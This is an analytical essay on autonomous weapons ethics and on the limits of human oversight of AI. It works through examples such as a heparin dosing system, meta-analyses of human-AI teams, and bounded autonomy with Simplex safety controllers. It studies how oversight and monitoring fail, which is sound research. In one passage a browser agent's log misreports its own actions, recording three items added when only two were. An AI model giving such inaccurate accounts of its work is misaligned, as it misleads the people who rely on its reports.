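In 2004, Andreas Matthias had described the same problem for learning machines in general and called it a responsibility gap. If an army insisted on blaming the officer who sends the weapon, officers would sometimes be, in Sparrow's words, "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

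A weapon that never made a mistake would commit no crimes, and Skerker and colleagues say it is then mysterious why it should matter that nobody could answer for one. But a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people do will still sometimes kill soldiers who have surrendered, so Sparrow's question of who is responsible remains. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes it as certain that robots will err, and argues that military robots should be able to respond properly when people blame them. Such a machine would be easier to correct, though correcting it may not amount to holding it responsible.

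In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reject the claim that a machine's partial autonomy excuses the people who deploy it. Child soldiers are also partly autonomous, but the adults who arm them are responsible for the killings that follow. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone shares responsibility for a crash.

Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and Simpson and Müller call the reliability it ought to have its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years rainstorm destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, if morality allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 enemy fighters, and its makers and users met that standard, nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

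Simpson and Müller argue that whether morality allows this depends on how the weapon redistributes risk. The civilians never agreed to the weapon, and it protects soldiers who would otherwise have had to fight. Simpson and Müller compare policies for 20 million people who each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die if nobody acts.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
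|---|---|---|
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Fewer people die under the sacrifice than under the equal cut, but the sacrifice is objectionable because it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that others are safer. The unequal cut makes everyone safer, though some more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the unequal cut, leaving the army's own soldiers with no risk and enemy civilians with less risk than before. The larger equal cut would be fairer, but these weapons can't provide it because they remove one side's soldiers from danger and not the other side's civilians.

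According to one reply to Sparrow's objection, a weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Both conditions concern performance, so for anyone who accepts this reply, tests could answer the objection.

Others reply that a person can still be held responsible. Schieman treats the weapon as a tool and thinks that people's existing moral understanding of war is enough to decide who is to blame for its wrongful killings. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that such weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That would ensure that someone resigned or stood trial,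 but it is less clear that it would make the person guilty, since people can agree to accept the penalty for a stranger's crime without being guilty of it.

Riesen thinks it would be good to spread responsibility. Young soldiers now bear much of the moral burden of war, and he expects autonomous weapons to shift it to commanders, companies and governments. He argues that shared blame does less harm in total, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100. But people with a small share of the blame may take less care. Riesen answers that this can't change how the machine behaves. Taking less care could still affect how thoroughly engineers test the machine and where officers send it.

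The responsibility gap is therefore a problem in principle only in the sense that making the weapon more accurate would not close it, unless the weapon became flawless. A fair rule about who answers for the weapon's mistakes might close it.

### Respect for the person killed

In his later paper, Sparrow argues that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to respect them. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, attackers must treat their targets as persons and direct the attack at something about them, such as their being enemy fighters. Sparrow says that when a machine chooses the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die. Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued similarly in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over life and death.

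Sparrow sees a problem with his own argument. It works best if the machine does the killing, but a machine that is not a moral agent may be only the means by which an officer kills. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If using those weapons is compatible with the respect Nagel requires, it is hard to see why using an autonomous weapon could not be.

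Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. He notes that under just war theory, soldiers may attack an enemy with weapons that will leave him dying of burns, but may not mutilate his corpse, although this causes no suffering. He argues that mutilation is wrong because of what it expresses, which depends partly on shared attitudes. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and takes this to mean that people think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics of these weapons would like, but thinks it can still justify a ban.

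Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. People disliked self-checkout machines and then got used to them, and few people now think artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face. They expect people's horror of killer robots to fade in the same way. They may be wrong, since most people will never encounter such weapons in everyday life. But if they are right, Sparrow's fallback argument would lose its force even if the weapons stayed the same.

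Skerker and colleagues look for a firmer basis by asking why a soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle doesn't wrong him. Their answer is that people who join an army in effect give enemy soldiers permission to attack them and receive the same permission in return. From this they argue:

1. Soldiers give this permission only to those who can bear moral duties, which requires understanding the value of a human life.
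2. A machine can't understand this, because it has no life of its own to value and no death to fear.
3. An officer who has the permission can't pass it on to something that could not have received it directly.
4. Therefore, an officer who lets a machine choose its targets wrongs the soldiers it kills.

They compare the officer to an accountant, who may read a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm. The argument requires only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, not that they have good motives. A rifle is acceptable under this argument because the soldier who fires it chooses the target.

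The argument depends on a disputed view of war. Many philosophers deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are permitted to kill those who resist them. Michael Robillard raises another challenge in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He argues that the machine makes no decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it, and that responsibility for the killing lies with the designers.

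Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers exchange permissions with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an enemy could permissibly attack a retired engineer for work on an aircraft 30 years earlier. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon could therefore claim the permission, but Skerker and colleagues reply that the machine's own choices come between the officer and the target. They do not say how much the machine must decide for this to be true.

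### The civilians whom a machine would spare

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of autonomous weapons. As Sparrow reports, Arkin thinks robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger, will have better sensors, and can risk their own destruction while confirming a target. He is comparing robots with actual soldiers, who he says behave quite badly.

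Sparrow thinks this is the wrong comparison because the standard for not killing innocent people is perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Perfection is a good standard for judging a soldier, but an army that has to fight must choose between imperfect forces. If human soldiers would kill 30 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 20, refusing to use the machines means ten more civilians die. It is reasonable to ask why respect for enemy fighters should matter more than those ten lives.

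Some defenders add that civilians would choose the machines themselves. Sparrow replies that their consent would mean little, because the army is threatening them either way. He is right that their consent would not justify the attack, but it would still be a reason to prefer the machines if the attack was going to happen anyway.

Riesen argues that armies should also protect their own soldiers from unnecessary danger, guilt and psychological harm. He therefore thinks a machine need only match the average performance of drones with human controllers. He adds that a robot can use less deadly methods than a frightened soldier would, because no one dies if the robot is lost. The engineer John Canning, for example, has proposed a machine that would destroy guns instead of the people carrying them. Riesen acknowledges that remotely piloted machines could do this too, so it is mainly a reason to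 keep soldiers at a distance. All these gains could disappear if governments fought more wars because wars had become safer, an objection that Simpson and Müller call serious.

### Driverless cars, triage and prison sentences

Purves and colleagues wanted to single out weapons, but a driverless car might also have to choose which of two pedestrians to hit, and it couldn't make that choice for moral reasons either. They argue that cars, unlike weapons, exist to make travel safer rather than to kill, and will rarely face the deadly choices that weapons will face constantly. They are not greatly troubled if these differences don't hold up, because they think any AI that decides matters of life and death should have to meet a high standard, and perhaps none can.

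Dombrovszki objects that nobody has said how many deadly choices are too many. This objection is fair, since a choice that is wrong in itself doesn't become acceptable by being rare. He also argues that the purpose of using autonomous weapons in a just war is to protect the innocent and bring peace sooner. This argument is weaker, because even if an army hopes to protect people, it does so by deliberately killing others. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, by contrast, something has gone wrong, and its makers would have preferred that the pedestrian live.

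The argument from permission is harder to confine to war. Skerker and colleagues extend it to civilians, who they say accept the risk of dying in a lawful attack only if those who impose it understand the value of life. If pedestrians accept the risks of traffic on the same condition, a driverless car wrongs everyone it endangers, even if, like Waymo's cars, it injures far fewer people than human drivers do. One could reply that the company imposes the risk through the car, but an army could say the same about its autonomous weapons.

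Triage means ranking patients when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Suppose two patients need the only available ventilator, and a program gives it to the one more likely to survive. The other may die, and the program has no moral reasons for its choice. But nobody intends that death, and neither patient had a special right to the ventilator. If their chances were equal, many people would accept a coin toss, and a coin has no moral reasons either. So it can't always be wrong to let something without moral reasons decide who lives. The argument about rules is stronger if the hospital also wants to consider whether a patient has young children, because it is hard to say in advance how much that should count.

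Hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between two prison sentences. A sentence should respond to what the offender did, and the offender should be able to dispute it. Skerker and colleagues quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who describes due process as including a right to question the rules and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". Even a machine that always chose the same sentence as a wise judge could deny the offender that appeal. However, cameras already trigger speeding fines in many countries, and few drivers say this violates their dignity. The fines are small, and drivers can usually contest them in court. People may object less to a machine proposing a punishment than to its making the final decision on a serious one.

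In both punishment and killing in war, someone deliberately harms a particular person and claims that something about that person justifies it. That person can reasonably want whoever makes the claim to understand it. This explains why people can object to a robot soldier and still ride in a driverless car, but it doesn't prove that a machine must never decide whom to punish or kill.

The heparin system is more like the ventilator program. Its overdoses are accidents, and many patients can agree beforehand to let it set their dose, whereas an enemy soldier never agrees to be targeted. A nurse who thinks it disrespectful to let a machine control the pump would need a different argument from the ones about weapons, especially if the patient prefers the machine.

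### Unsafe, or wrong for another reason

The argument that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules is partly about safety. If it is right, machines will keep killing people they should have spared. Amodei may have meant something like this when he said that autonomous weapons lack the judgment of professional troops. The responsibility gap affects safety indirectly, since armies that are never held responsible for deaths may do less to prevent them.

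The arguments from right reasons and respect are not about safety in the ordinary sense. If a machine shoots an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully have shot, he is no more badly injured than if the soldier had shot him. Any additional wrong lies in how the decision was made. One could count disrespect as a harm and call the machine unsafe for that reason, but then no record of deaths and injuries could show that it was safe.

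Calling all of these objections "unsafe in principle" leads people to use the wrong evidence. Sparrow's complaint is about respect, so a defence ministry does not answer it by citing a low rate of civilian deaths, and a campaigner who shares it does not support it by publicising a robot's errors.

Some evidence bears on objections based on respect. Sparrow's fallback argument requires that people regard killing by machine as degrading, and surveys can show whether they still do. Performance also matters to anyone who agrees with Purves and colleagues that a large enough benefit could outweigh their objection, and anyone who holds that view should be able to say roughly how many lives a machine would have to save. Performance data can't refute the view that no number would be enough, but anyone who holds it has to justify accepting civilian deaths that a better machine would have prevented.

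## Requiring a human decision, and how well it works

People who object to full autonomy for different reasons often propose the same rule, that a person must approve each consequential action before it happens. A doctor who fears tenfold overdoses would have a nurse approve every heparin rate, and so would a nurse who thinks a machine should never control the pump unsupervised. Whether the rule works depends on whether the approval is meant to catch errors or to keep a person in control.

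### What the person is there to do

The doctor wants a reviewer who catches errors. Others want a reviewer who exercises judgement, or one who will answer for the result.

| What the reviewer supplies | Objection it is meant to answer | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catching | The system errs too often, or pursues the wrong goal | Notice wrong outputs and correct them, without spoiling right ones |
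| Judgement | Nobody can write down everything that matters, or a machine can't decide for the right reasons | Form a view of the case and act on it |
| Responsibility | Nobody would answer for the machine's decisions | Have enough understanding and control to deserve blame for a bad one |

A reviewer can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A nurse who approves every rate without looking adds no judgement, even if all the rates are right. A second computer program might catch more errors than any nurse, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a human judgement. A hospital can make a nurse answerable for the pump by changing the job description, even if the nurse could not have spotted a mistake.

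Debates about weapons usually combine these jobs in the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take it to mean that people understand how a system decides, can intervene effectively, and can trace responsibility for what it does. They note that people on different sides support the idea but disagree about how to apply it. The disagreement may arise because some mainly want fewer mistakes and others want someone to be accountable.

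In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a narrower standard, judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding aim is for the reviewer to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A more demanding aim is to also find and override the system's errors. The most demanding is to intervene only when the system is wrong, so that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Experiments can show whether a reviewer achieves any of these aims, but the results can't satisfy someone who wants a human decision for its own sake.

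### Watching a machine that seldom fails

When engineers automate a chemical plant or an aircraft, they usually keep a person on hand for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this person's job harder, drawing most of her examples from industrial plants.

One problem is that, according to experiments, even a highly motivated person can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to write down the readings may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

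Operators also lose skills they don't use, so a former expert may be out of practice when they take over. By then something has probably gone wrong, which makes the job harder than usual. They may also lack a sense of what the process has been doing, which operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A nurse who qualified after the hospital installed the heparin system might never have worked out a rate unaided.

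Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose a loose connection lets some heparin leak before it reaches the patient. Blood tests show the patient's blood is clotting too fast, so the system raises the infusion rate until the results return to normal, and the nurse sees nothing wrong. When someone tightens the connection, the patient suddenly receives far too much heparin.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the person monitoring a machine may have nothing to check it against. The hospital bought the system because it sets doses better than the staff do, and now asks the staff to confirm that the doses are right. When they disagree with the system, they may well be the ones who are wrong. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, which is close to the truth for subtle errors but seems too strong for gross ones, since a nurse who couldn't calculate the best dose can still see that a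 dose is ten times yesterday's.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on two related tendencies. Complacency means checking a machine too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do on most wards. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, as when a nurse confirms a rate that the patient's chart contradicts.

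Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects people who work in teams, so adding a second nurse would not necessarily prevent it. Training is still useful. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice, but she meant training in how to run the process. Telling nurses to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much.

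### Experiments on people and AI together

These findings explain how review can fail, but not how often it does more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how people and AI each performed alone and how they performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues extracted 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

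| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Whichever was better alone, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
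| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One group of researchers in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it.

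A nurse who approves a heparin rate is choosing between options and has the final say, as a person did in more than 95 per cent of the combinations studied. If the system sets better doses than the nurses do, requiring their approval may well make the doses worse on average. Human review therefore seems most useful when the system is worse than the reviewer, and it may do more harm than good as the system improves.

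This is a strong reason to test human review, but doesn't show that hospitals should abandon it. The experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who wrongly changes several correct doses but stops a fatal one can lower the average while saving a life. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people recruited online, who had no patients at risk. Results also varied widely between experiments.

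Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 effect sizes apply to the second comparison, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

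AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and say larger, independent audits are needed. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the general pattern more credible.

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than checking a single answer, because a mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company work with an agent that operates a web browser. The participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, and the agent had to ask before taking an irreversible action. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the participant and the agent got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In an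 easier task, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to an online food order, but the agent had added only two.

The researchers then built an interface that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and tested it with 12 participants, who found errors faster (*g* = −0.65 for time) but with hardly any change in accuracy (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

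These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants, and results from ordering a pizza may not apply to dosing a patient. (The paper also misreports the 2024 meta-analysis as finding that people and AI together do worse than either alone.) But a hospital that chose a review screen because nurses found it quick and reassuring could make the same mistake as the participants.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

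A reviewer removes some errors and introduces others, so the hospital needs to know both rates. Suppose the heparin system issues 100,000 orders and 0.5 per cent are wrong, so 500 are wrong and 99,500 are right. One nurse catches 80 per cent of the wrong orders and another catches 30 per cent. Each mistakenly changes 0.2 per cent of the right orders.

| | No review | Reviewer who catches 80% | Reviewer who catches 30% |
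|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that get through | 500 | 100 | 350 |
| Right orders that the reviewer makes wrong | 0 | 199 | 199 |
| Total wrong orders | 500 | 299 | 549 |

The more careful nurse prevents about two errors in five. The other wrongly changes only one correct order in 500, but there are so many correct orders that patients end up with more wrong orders than if nobody had checked.

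In general, if a share *e* of orders is wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those but makes a share *f* of the correct ones wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). With the figures above, *c* has to be more than about 40 per cent. Real reviewers can be close to that threshold. In the Kenyan clinics whose records physicians examined, clinicians kept about 42 per cent of the language model's harmful recommendations out of their final notes.

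Now suppose a new version of the system gets only 0.1 per cent of orders wrong, or 100 in 100,000. A nurse who still makes 0.2 per cent of correct orders wrong will introduce about 200 errors, so review would do more harm than good even if the nurse caught all of the system's mistakes. In practice the nurse would probably catch a smaller share than before, because errors would be a fifth as common. Someone who defends human approval only as a way of catching errors should therefore be prepared to give it up once the system is accurate enough.

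Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which could mislead the hospital. Perhaps ten of the original 500 wrong orders are tenfold overdoses, and the less careful nurse catches nine of them because they are so conspicuous, while the orders this nurse spoils are only slightly off. Then 549 errors with review could be much better for patients than 500 without it. (A simple limit on the pump might have stopped the same nine overdoses, though, without changing any right orders.)

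To measure these rates, the hospital could mix known errors into a set of practice orders, which would be less risky than planting them among live ones. Bainbridge warned that if managers deliberately made the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it.

### Whether an unreliable system can still give advice

The reviewer's weakness also matters to the argument about Claude and weapons. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 covered fully autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, in which software can suggest a target and a person decides whether to strike. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks that this distinction is superficial. As she told Democracy Now!, the difference is that decision support keeps a human in the loop when selecting a target. The argument that Khlaaf makes runs roughly as follows:

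1. By Anthropic's own account, its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.
2. Decision support often differs only in that a person approves the target.
3. Automation bias is likely to affect that person.
4. Therefore, the models are too unreliable for decision support as well.

Villar (2026) has a similar worry in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She accepts that a red line against unsupervised weapons may have ethical value, but thinks it suggests that the mere presence of a person who authorises the strike is the central safeguard.

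The conclusion follows only if automation bias makes the person nearly useless as a check, and the experiments don't show that it always does. The bird photographs are a counterexample to the general principle, since they show that a system can be too unreliable to act alone and still give useful advice. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for people working alone, but people who consulted it were right 90 per cent of the time.

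Targeting may be more like spotting fake reviews than identifying birds. People could look at the bird themselves, whereas an analyst with a minute to assess a target may have only the software's summary. The software may also change how many targets analysts consider. Suppose that analysts working alone find 20 targets a day, two of them wrong. A model then proposes 100, of which half are wrong, in line with Khlaaf's claim that generative AI is often about 50 per cent accurate. If the analysts approve all the right ones and reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones, they will approve 60 targets, ten of them wrong. If they reject only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, they will approve 85, including 35 wrong ones. In the better case they find many more real targets than before, but they also approve five times as many mistaken strikes.

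Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until militaries meet several conditions, including keeping the speed and scale of their systems within users' cognitive capacities and ensuring that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. If an army met those conditions, the third premise would support Khlaaf's conclusion much less. A direct test would give analysts cases with known answers, under realistic time pressure, and compare their decisions with and without the model.

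Khlaaf also says that, whatever the level of oversight, language models fall far short of the reliability long required of safety-critical systems. That claim doesn't depend on automation bias, but assessing it requires a figure for how reliable a system that only advises must be, which may be lower than for one that acts alone. Anthropic has since dropped the distinction between advising and acting alone for targeting software, and its rules now bar that use altogether.

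### How a review rule can excuse a bad system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a requirement for human review can make matters worse even if the reviewers do no damage themselves. He surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that officials remain free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. (The EU's AI Act also includes an oversight duty, for high-risk systems.) Green's argument has three steps:

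1. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they can't, because they often defer to bad advice and override good advice.
3. Therefore, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without correcting the flaws.

He adds that when the algorithm causes harm, the policies let vendors and government agencies shift the blame to the official who was supposed to be checking it.

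One of his cases is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a commercial program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep using such estimates, with certain warnings, partly because judges remained free to disagree with them. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can tell when an estimate is wrong, which is hard when the company won't disclose how the program works.

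The evidence for Green's second premise is fairly strong, at least for the kinds of review that researchers have tested. His conclusion also depends on what would happen without the policy. If a hospital installs the heparin pump only because a nurse must approve each rate, and that review is ineffective, then the policy has exposed patients to a system they would have been better off without. If the hospital would have installed the pump anyway, the review may only waste the nurse's time. Researchers can rarely observe what a hospital would have done without the policy.

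Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight rather than letting governments run algorithms without review. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed kind of human review works. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This still relies on human judgement, but people would exercise it once, with time and evidence, instead of hundreds of times in a shift.

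The hospital could do something similar by testing nurses on the system's orders before it connected the pump, and publishing the results. Such approval can become outdated when the vendor changes the software, and an army at war is unlikely to wait for a public vote. But the proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on human review, which seems right given how often such review works poorly.

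### What a useful reviewer needs

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, approval is mostly a formality unless reviewers are competent, have usable evidence and enough time to weigh it, and have both the authority and the practical means to change the outcome. Meeting each of these conditions takes resources.

Reviewing 100,000 heparin orders at a minute each takes about 1,670 hours. If one order in 200 is wrong, a nurse will work for more than three hours, on average, between errors. Reviewing orders is more active than watching a dial, but a nurse's attention could easily lapse in that time.

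A nurse also needs information that doesn't come from the system, which means seeing the original chart and sometimes the patient. If the system has recorded the wrong weight for a patient and shows the nurse only its own summary, the wrong rate will look right. The check would be even more independent if the nurse wrote down a rate before seeing the system's. That would remove much of the temptation to agree with the system, but would use up the time it was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

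Reviewers have to keep practising to stay competent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. If nurses set some heparin rates by hand, and the system is better at it than they are, a few patients will get worse doses so that the nurses can keep their skills. A simulator avoids this, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate faults they don't know about.

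A nurse has to be able to refuse a rate in practice as well as on paper. If approving it takes one click and refusing it takes a form and a call to a doctor, tired nurses will approve rates they doubt. Managers who complain about every delay will have the same effect. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person has the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. A nurse in that position can do little to protect patients, and the hospital would be unfair to blame the nurse afterwards.

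The system may also have to change to suit the reviewer. Bainbridge noted that if an operator must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods the operator understands and at a pace the operator can follow, even when another design would be more efficient. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a dosing program that nurses can check and a more accurate one that they can't.

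Even a well-equipped nurse approving individual orders sees only a few patients, and may not notice that the system gives slightly low doses to everyone with kidney disease. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend that other people monitor results across many cases and have the power to order changes to the system. Such monitoring can detect these patterns, though too late for the first patients affected.

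### Where nobody can review in time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that having a human in the loop allows direct oversight in high-stakes settings but is often impractical. Some decisions happen too fast for a person to review, human mistakes can compound the system's, and automation bias weakens the review.

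Speed is the hardest of these to overcome. Better training or a better screen would not have let a trader approve each sale in the flash crash of 2010. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle industrial failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. When a system has to act that fast, a rule that a person must approve every action amounts to a ban on the system, and supporters of the rule should defend it as a ban.

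The volume of AI agents' actions, as well as their speed, makes human approval difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long, complex chains of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, which developers and users would choose based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. They could relax these requirements as an agent proved reliable.

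That should suit the doctor, who wants someone to catch tenfold overdoses and would see less need to check a system that had stopped producing them. Someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill would still object, because for them a weapon's record of reliability is no reason to let it start making that decision. If no person can make the decision in time, they have to oppose using the weapon at all.

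## Letting a system act alone within set limits

When nurses can't usefully approve every heparin rate, a hospital can use bounded autonomy, which means setting limits in advance and letting the system act within them without approval. People still decide the limits, but not each dose.

### What the limits cover

The limits have several parts, which the table applies to the heparin system.

| Part | What it settles | The heparin system |
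|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | What the system is for | Adjusting heparin, but not starting treatment or choosing another drug |
| Operating conditions | When and where it may act | Adults on one ward, with a blood result less than six hours old |
| Permitted actions | What it may do | Change the rate or order a blood test |
| Caps | How much it may do | At most a 10 per cent change an hour, and never above a maximum for the patient's weight |
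| Reversibility | What people can undo | A doctor can stop the pump or give an antidote, but neither undoes a bleed in the brain |
| Handover rule | What happens at a limit | Follow the printed chart and call a doctor |

The system needs both caps because, if it raised the rate by 10 per cent every hour, it would more than double the rate in eight hours without breaking the hourly cap. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests that organisations set such boundaries at the planning stage, for example by limiting the tools and outside systems an AI agent can use.

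In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions on its own within set limits. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients must confirm they are in Utah, and the system refers uncertain cases to doctors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, it may not renew pain drugs, drugs for attention deficit disorder, or injectables, which would exclude heparin.

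Engineers call the conditions in which a driverless car is designed to operate its operational design domain. These may include a mapped area, types of road, a top speed, the weather and the time of day. A car can easily check whether it is inside the mapped area, but it has more difficulty detecting that rain has become too heavy or that a familiar road has changed, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

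A self-driving car travelling at 65 miles an hour can't safely switch off when it reaches one of its set limits. It has to hand over to an alert driver or, if there is none, find somewhere safe to stop. Even stopping can do harm, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to the kerb.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Limits protect patients only if something enforces them when the system makes a mistake. The Simplex architecture enforces limits by pairing a complex program that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008).

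Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works, but can't prove that a fast one does. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or remove any. A quick check then determines whether the list is in order. If the fast program takes too long or fails the check, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is always correct.

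Often nobody can tell whether a command to a machine is correct. Sha's solution, Simplex, checks whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after the command, so that a simple controller could take over. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, a design with more than 25 years of use. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

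*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides a Simplex system into four parts. In the heparin system, these could be an AI program that proposes rates, the printed chart as the simple controller, a monitor that follows the blood results, and a switch that selects which rate reaches the pump. The simple controller can be very basic. In a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, it only rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

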